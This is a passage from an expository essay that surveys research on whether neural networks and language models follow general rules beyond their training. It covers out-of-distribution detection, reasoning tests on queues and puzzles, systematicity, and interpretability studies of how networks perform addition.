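Neural networks rarely come with a theorem about which properties of the data they need, so engineers usually try to detect unfamiliar inputs directly, which is called *out-of-distribution detection*. A simple detector raises an alarm when the network gives no class a high probability. The drift towards constant predictions that Kang and colleagues observed suggests that this should work on average, but the detector misses any unfamiliar input that the network classifies confidently. It is also a weak defence against deliberate attacks. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a study in which Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten detectors of adversarial inputs that they examined.

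A detector trained only on familiar inputs has no examples of the unfamiliar ones it is supposed to find. If some unfamiliar inputs look exactly like familiar ones, no detector can separate them, however much data it has. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves several impossibility results of this general kind and also finds conditions under which a detector can be learned. Some of the assumptions behind the impossibility results may not hold in practice.

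Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, note that detectors work reasonably well despite the pessimistic theory. The gap may arise partly because the theory usually requires a single amount of training data to be enough in every possible situation. They show that several negative results become positive if the necessary amount may vary with the situation. However, someone who doesn't know which situation they are in doesn't know when they have enough data.

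Language models can also be asked ordinary-looking questions with false premises, such as which year Einstein won his second Nobel Prize, when he won only one. The words and form are common, so a detector of unusual text may not flag the question. To decline or correct it, the model has to use what it has learned about Einstein. Conversely, the detector may flag an oddly worded question that is easy to answer.

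A fair test of when a model abstains must therefore include both questions it should answer and questions it shouldn't, just as Goldwasser and colleagues limit errors and rejections together. The scoring also matters, because guessing is always at least as good as declining if a wrong answer scores no lower than a refusal. With the rewards that Kang and colleagues used, answering is better than declining only if the chance of being right is above 80 percent, because a wrong answer loses four times what a correct one gains. A model can apply this rule only if its confidence is accurate. Even if it is right on 90 percent of the familiar questions where it reports 90 percent confidence, it may be right less or more often on other kinds of questions.

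### A robot that checks its designers' assumptions

Cao, Gautam and colleagues describe a more direct approach in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*. The designers list the assumptions that the robot's decision-making algorithms make and write a small program to check each one while the robot works. For example, a navigation system may assume that sensor readings vary little, that the sensors can detect nearby objects, and that stationary objects stay in the same place on the robot's map. Other programs monitor progress on the task.

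The reports from these checks form a profile of the run so far. The method looks for earlier runs with similar profiles and uses them to adjust the performance expected under normal conditions. Suppose a robot normally crosses a maze in 100 seconds, but its map has become inconsistent. If similar runs took 60 seconds longer than expected, the new estimate is 160 seconds. If the limit is 150 seconds, the robot can report early that it will probably fail, so someone can help it or give the task to another robot.

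Cao and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, one in a maze and one moving through continuous space, and on a real robot arranging blocks by shape and colour. In some runs, they changed the environment or the hardware halfway through. They report that the method predicted performance accurately and in real time. Unlike testable learning, it has no guarantee for conditions that the earlier runs don't cover, but designers can use it to identify which assumption failed.

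The main drawback is that writing the checks takes time that, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge, the designers could have spent making the robot better at its task. The list of assumptions may also be incomplete. If nobody thought to check whether the wheels grip the floor, the robot may not detect that the floor is slippery until it has fallen behind.

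## Do language models follow a rule beyond the cases they were trained on?

A language model is a network trained on a vast amount of writing to predict the next piece of text. Nobody has a list of its assumptions like the one a robot's designers can make for its navigation software. Nobody knows exactly which cases its training covered either, so it is hard to measure how far a new question is from them. Researchers can instead choose a simple rule and write increasingly long problems that need only that rule. A model that has learned the rule should solve the longer problems too, apart from occasional mistakes, which become more likely as the problems get longer.

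### Who is in front of whom?

Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this with queues of people. A program puts n names in a random order, writes one statement for each pair of neighbours, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and shuffles the n − 1 statements. The question is whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other, and the right answer is yes for half the queues. Queue lengths run from 4 names to 1,024, doubling each time, with 200 queues at each length.

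Jiang and Zhai give the model every queue twice, in separate prompts. The second version rewords some of the statements, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy", and shuffles everything again. The facts, the question and the answer stay the same. They call their approach *competence-based evaluation*, after Chomsky's distinction between knowing a language and using it. A model meets their condition only if it answers both versions correctly at every length. As they point out, a finite test can show that a model fails this condition but not that it meets it.

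Accuracy on each version doesn't determine how often a model gets both right. If it is 75 percent accurate on each, it may answer both correctly for anything from 50 to 75 percent of the queues. These are the results for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that answers without writing out any reasoning:

| | 4 names | 1,024 names | Tossing a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions right | 97.0% | 56.8% | 25% |
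| Exactly one right | 2.5% | 32.7% | 50% |
| Both wrong | 0.5% | 10.5% | 25% |
| Average accuracy | 98.3% | 73.1% | 50% |

With 1,024 names the model still does much better than chance, but for a third of the queues, whether it succeeds depends on which version it gets.

Some of this inconsistency would occur even with identical wording, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. When Jiang and Zhai sent GPT-4.1 the same prompt twice, its answers differed 3.6 percent of the time, compared with 12.1 percent for the two versions, averaged over all lengths. For the smaller GPT-5-mini, on queues of up to 256 names, the figures were about 21 and 32 percent, so most of its inconsistency may be random. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, reordering the statements changed accuracy by at most 1.4 points, while also rewording all of them lowered it by another 9 to 11 points.

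Other changes in wording also affected the answers. When "left of" and "right of" replaced "in front of" and "behind", GPT-4.1's accuracy on the first version fell from 93 to 71 percent, and the model answered yes to 78 percent of the questions. Jiang and Zhai also invented two direction words, "vorpward" and "morpward", and explained in the prompt that they are opposites. With these words, no model's answers to the two versions agreed noticeably more often than chance.

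The test has a shortcut, which Jiang and Zhai point out themselves. The person at either end of the queue appears in only one statement. If Amy is at one end and her statement puts her in front of Bob, she must be at the front, and the other 1,022 statements don't matter. A model that looks up this one statement gives the same answers as a model that works out the order. The two methods would differ only on questions about people in the middle, who appear in two statements each. Because the questions don't require long chains of inference, the failures aren't evidence that models can't carry them out.

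An earlier version of the test accidentally contained an easier shortcut. Each prompt includes a list of the names, which the program had put in queue order. After extra training on such prompts, a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, reached at least 99 percent accuracy at every length up to 2,048 names. When Jiang and Zhai shuffled the list, its accuracy fell to about 64 percent, roughly five points higher than before the training. Near-perfect results on much longer problems can therefore come from a rule unrelated to the intended one.

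### More reasoning, longer queues

GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, can write out reasoning before it answers, and the user can set how much effort it spends. The table shows its accuracy on the two versions:

| Reasoning effort | 4 to 1,024 names: original | Reworded | 2,048 names: original | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 82.6% | 67.0% | 67.5% |
| Low | 97.7% | 96.9% | 64.5% | 53.0% |
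| Medium | 99.4% | 98.8% | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| High | 99.9% | 99.4% | 94.0% | 65.0% |

With high effort, the model makes almost no mistakes up to 1,024 names. At 2,048, it gives different answers to the two versions of about a third of the queues. It didn't run out of space, since it wrote about 16,600 tokens of reasoning on average for the reworded version, with a limit of 65,536. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

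The model begins to fail somewhere between 1,024 and 2,048 names, but Jiang and Zhai don't attribute this to length alone, because the position of the reworded statements also changes. In the shorter queues they all come from the same end, while at 2,048 names they are scattered along the queue. Even at the shorter lengths, scattering lowers GPT-5.4's accuracy without reasoning from 82.6 to 74.9 percent. Testing high effort on shorter queues with scattered rewording would help separate the two causes.

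The study doesn't include the stronger models released since GPT-5.4, so its figures are weak evidence of what the best current models can do. They are more useful for comparing one model's performance under different conditions.

### Puzzles with thousands of moves

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) reported a more dramatic failure in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five discs and 1,023 for ten.

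The models solved small puzzles well, but their accuracy dropped to zero beyond a certain size. Near that size they also began to write shorter reasoning, although they had room for more. Putting a correct solution procedure in the prompt made little difference.

The collapse partly reflects the scoring, because one wrong move makes the whole solution count as wrong. A model that gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time, however many discs there are, will solve the puzzle 88 percent of the time with seven discs, 36 percent with ten, and almost never with 13. The scoring doesn't explain why the models reasoned less on harder puzzles, though.

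Lawsen (2025) made two further objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that he later said had begun as a joke and contained errors. The first was that the models didn't have room to write out the longest solutions. If a move takes ten tokens, a 13-disc solution needs about 82,000 tokens, more than the limit of roughly 64,000. The second was that some puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the test counted every answer as a failure.

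The objection about impossible puzzles is clearly right. Output limits can explain only the failures on the largest towers, since ten discs would need only about 10,000 tokens. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) repeated both tests. It let the models give their Tower of Hanoi solutions in stages, but they still had trouble from about eight discs, which take 255 moves. When it used only solvable River Crossing puzzles, however, the models solved some with more than 100 pairs.

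Lawsen also reported that models could write a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi for 15 discs. Asking for a program is a natural way to separate knowing the rule from carrying it out, since many people who could write the program would also make a mistake somewhere in a thousand moves. However, many textbooks contain that program, so a model may have memorized it. An unfamiliar puzzle with an equally short solution would be a better test.

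### Which rules extend to longer inputs?

Small transformers trained from scratch offer cleaner evidence, because researchers know exactly which input lengths the training covered. These networks extend some rules to longer inputs but not others, and the difference can seem arbitrary. For example, they may copy a long list correctly if no item repeats but fail if some items repeat.

Zhou and colleagues (2023) proposed in *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?* that a transformer tends to extend a rule to unfamiliar lengths if a short program can carry out the rule at every length, using only operations that are easy for a transformer. For example, a short program can copy a list without repeats by finding the last item it wrote in the original list and writing the item after it. This program fails on the list A, B, A, C, because A is followed by B in one place and C in another. The network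 would have to keep track of its position instead, which is harder at unfamiliar lengths.

Another hard case is parity, which asks whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Changing any single digit reverses the answer, however long the string. Writing down a running result makes the rule easier, because each step then depends only on the previous result and the next digit. Written reasoning can therefore let a network apply the rule beyond its training cases when it otherwise wouldn't.

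*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang et al., 2024) proves a theorem that formalizes part of this explanation. It considers an ideal learner that picks the simplest transformer, by a particular measure, among those that are correct on all inputs up to some length. For rules in a certain class, this transformer is also correct on longer inputs once the training length is large enough. Ordinary training may not find the simplest transformer, so the theorem helps explain which rules a real model is more likely to follow on longer inputs, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

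Looking up one statement in a queue is similar to copying without repeats, so this theory suggests the shortcut should extend to long queues. When language models fail on long queues, the cause is probably not that a transformer can't represent a working rule.

### The network that was supposed to be systematic

In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks can't explain why human thought is *systematic*. For example, anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John". A system that stores "John", "Mary" and "saw" as separate symbols can recombine them, but a network might learn one sentence without the other.

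Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni claimed to have met this challenge in *Nature* in 2023. They trained a transformer on a large number of invented miniature languages, in which some words stand for coloured discs and others are instructions. For each language, the network receives a few examples in its prompt and has to interpret a new phrase. In ordinary words, the main test language had these three instructions:

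- "red thrice" means red, red, red
- "red surround blue" means red, blue, red
- "red after blue" means blue, red

One colour word appears only on its own in the examples, so the network has to combine it with the instructions for the first time in the test.

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested the same trained network on new phrases. Suppose blue is the colour that appears only on its own in the examples. The network correctly interpreted "blue surround blue after blue thrice", which was in the original tests, but often failed on "red surround blue after blue thrice", which should give three blues followed by red, blue, red. It got the new phrase right for only 46 percent of the possible pairings of made-up words with colours. Changing the order of the examples raised this to 64 percent.

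The network got the phrase right 62 percent of the time when green was the new colour and 16 percent when it was yellow, though neither the pairing nor the colour should matter. Goodale and Mascarenhas also tried 100 random phrases. The network was always right on 51 of them, always wrong on 25, and right for only some pairings on the other 24.

Length was an even clearer problem. The instructions in training always produced between two and eight discs. When Goodale and Mascarenhas changed "thrice" to mean nine times, the network couldn't learn it, and it couldn't learn to repeat a disc once either. For such instructions, it couldn't even copy an answer already in the prompt. They then retrained the network without instructions that produced four discs, and it couldn't reliably repeat a disc four times, although its training included shorter and longer repetitions.

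These results are strong evidence that this network is not systematic. Goodale and Mascarenhas also conclude that current networks without special built-in structure don't behave systematically, but that claim is much too broad to rest on tests of small networks with a fixed vocabulary. They also didn't test people on the new phrases. They are surely right that people would have no trouble repeating something four times. How people would interpret the longer phrase is less certain, because they might reasonably group its words differently, and 24 percent of the network's answers in the original test order matched another possible grouping.

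The wider evidence is mixed. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) reports that standard transformers are almost perfect at putting known words into familiar structures, but fail almost completely on structures that go beyond their training, such as deeper nesting. Later work attributes part of this failure to quirks in the tests' notation, and transformers did significantly better once researchers removed them. In one clear success, models trained only on sentences in which the verb is next to its subject could still make the two agree when many words separated them.

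### Missing ability or poor performance?

People who accept all the results still disagree about what failures like these show. Danny Fox and Roni Katzir hold that language models have no meaningful split between competence and performance. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Ziv, Lan and colleagues, 2026), which Katzir co-wrote, summarises the argument. People find deeply nested sentences hard because their memory is limited. But there is no reason to expect that more time or memory would change how a language model handles such sentences, so nothing separates what it knows from what it does.

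Fox and Katzir argue against the proposal that language models are themselves good theories of human language. Another of their points is that people can recognise a sentence as correct but unlikely, or as likely but wrong. For example, "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" is wrong, but mistakes of this kind are common. A model outputs probabilities, and it is unclear whether anything inside it corresponds to correctness rather than likelihood.

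Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf take the opposite view of failures. According to *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025), they argue that a test may hide an ability a model has, for instance by making other demands. Many language models have miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". A model may receive this word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so it has no direct access to the letters. The mistake then comes more from how the model receives the word than from an inability to count.

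People make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", even though they know the story is about Noah. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that a failure counts as evidence against an ability only if lacking that ability is the best explanation for the failure.

People could use this reasoning to excuse any failure. An explanation is worth taking seriously if it predicts which change will remove the error. The explanation for "strawberry" predicts that a model will do better when spaces separate the letters, which is easy to check. Someone who attributes an error to a long, confusing prompt should also be able to name a change that would make the error less likely without giving away the answer.

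*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) proposes that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", and defines trying for a machine. The paper counts the division of text into tokens, the random choice of words and any hidden instructions as conditions of the test, not as parts of the model. A claim about what a model can do is therefore incomplete unless it states the test conditions. For example, GPT-5.4 can answer questions about queues of 1,024 names if it may reason first, but not reliably if it has to answer immediately.

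### Does extra reasoning settle the matter?

Miller and Chomsky's test for competence was whether a device can handle new cases when given more memory but no further instruction. GPT-5.4 seems to pass this test for queues of up to 1,024 names. Its accuracy rises from 77.1 to 99.9 percent when it writes out more reasoning, with no additional help in the prompts. The view that time and memory make no difference is therefore wrong as a general claim about language models. But these results are about queues, while Fox and Katzir were discussing nested sentences and grammatical agreement.

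One could also object that written reasoning gives the model a different method rather than more room to apply the old one. A model that answers immediately may rely on a bias toward answering yes and a rough search for the relevant statement. When it reasons in writing first, it can find the statement, copy it out and reword it. Developers have usually trained the model to do this, too.

Language models probably add differently when they write out their reasoning than when they don't, but this doesn't count for much against them. People also add differently in their heads and on paper, and we still credit them with knowing how to add. Because models work differently in the two cases, failures without written reasoning are weak evidence that a model lacks a rule.

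Errors that persist are more informative. A majority vote over repeated prompts should remove most random slips, like many of GPT-5-mini's, but not GPT-4.1's tendency to answer yes to questions about left and right. In queues of 2,048 names, more reasoning raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on the original wording from 67 to 94 percent, but its accuracy on the reworded version was no better than without reasoning. A lack of time or space is a poor explanation for that difference. An inability to interpret "behind" is also an unlikely cause, since the model made hardly any mistakes with that word in shorter queues.

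### Looking inside

Several explanations can fit the same behaviour, so some researchers look for the rule inside the network. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) sets out the conditions for showing that an internal state represents something, such as a position in a queue. The state must carry information about that thing, and the network must be able to use the information. This use must let the network behave consistently when circumstances change slightly, and the state must help cause the behaviour. Researchers can test the last condition by changing the state and checking whether the output changes to match.

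Yetman adds that a system with a good representation can still fail consistently, just as someone with a good map will keep getting lost if they always hold it the wrong way round.

Jiang and Zhai found something similar in Qwen3.5-9B. On queues of up to 32 names, the model answered yes to 96 percent of the original questions, so its accuracy was only 55.5 percent. They then trained a simple classifier to read the correct answer from the numbers inside the network. From the middle layers onwards, the classifier could tell whether the answer was yes or no about 90 percent of the time. The network therefore contained a good deal of information about the correct answer, but hardly used it when answering.

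When Jiang and Zhai rewarded the model for correct answers about other relations, such as who is older, its accuracy on these short queues rose to 87.5 percent, although only about 30 of the 600 training steps produced any learning signal. The model's tendency to say yes stayed nearly the same, but the correct answer influenced its output almost six times as strongly as before. Training the model to imitate correct answers for six other relations gave it perfect scores on those relations but left its accuracy on "in front of" almost unchanged.

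This is fairly good evidence that a model can have an ability that doesn't show in its answers. However, the hidden information may come from the one-statement shortcut, and it was harder to read in longer queues. For queues with 256 or more names, the model's answers to the two versions agreed no more often than chance, even after the successful training.

### A clock for addition

The most complete account of a learned rule comes from a very small network. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. The training data contained 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised these pairs, and much later in training it became almost perfectly accurate on the rest.

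It had learned to add the way a clock does. If the hour hand points to 8 and moves on by 7 hours, it points to 3. The network places each number on a circle with 113 positions, so that adding two numbers means adding their angles. It represents an angle by its sine and cosine and combines them with formulas from school trigonometry, such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

It then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum, so the correct answer gets the highest score, 1.

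The nearest wrong answer on a single circle scores about 0.998, so a tiny inaccuracy could make the network choose it. The network therefore uses several circles, each with the numbers in a different order, and adds up each answer's scores. An answer close to the correct one on one circle is usually far from it on another. When Nanda and colleagues removed the signals for these circles, the network could no longer add, but removing the rest did little harm.

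Kripke's objection was that many rules fit any finite table of answers. Here, a single method explains the whole table, including the 70 percent that the network never saw in training, and the experiments show that this method produces the answers. "It adds, up to small errors in the angles" describes this network much better than a list of 12,769 separate facts would. But the rule applies only within the table, because the network has no symbol for any number above 112.

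The same answers can also come from different methods. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong and colleagues, 2023) describes similar networks that learned the same kind of addition by a different geometric method. As with the two eight-digit calculators, nobody could tell from the correct answers alone which method a network used.

### A patchwork in larger models

Language models, which learn arithmetic along with everything else, use less tidy methods. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin and colleagues, 2024) examined several open models as they solved short sums without written steps. Many of the important neurons followed simple partial rules. For example, one neuron might respond only when the result lies within a certain range, and another when a number in the sum fits a certain pattern. Each neuron raises the scores of many possible answers, and the correct answer usually ends up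 with the highest total.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated that the total was near 92, and another worked out that the last digit was 5. Together these gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the usual school method of carrying the one. A model's explanation of its arithmetic is therefore poor evidence of the method it used.

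Approximate parts can give exact answers in this way, but only if the estimate is close enough. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. If the estimate is less than 5 away from the true total, the answer is always right, and if it is more than 5 away, the answer is wrong by at least 10. For a total of around 500,000, the estimate would have to be accurate to about one part in 100,000. So even if this method works perfectly for two-digit numbers, there is little reason to expect correct answers for six-digit ones.

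Other language models appear to use a method closer to the clock. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that three medium-sized models also arrange numbers in circles and add partly by rotation. The two findings are compatible, because a circle with ten positions is a good way to track the last digit. All these studies examined models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may work differently.

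A model that relies on a patchwork of partial methods at this level may still follow the general rule for addition. If it works through a long sum in writing, column by column, each step involves only two digits and perhaps a carried one, which its partial methods handle reliably. It then needs to keep its place and repeat the step until no digits are left. Children learn long addition in much the same way, by memorising the sums of single digits and learning when to carry.
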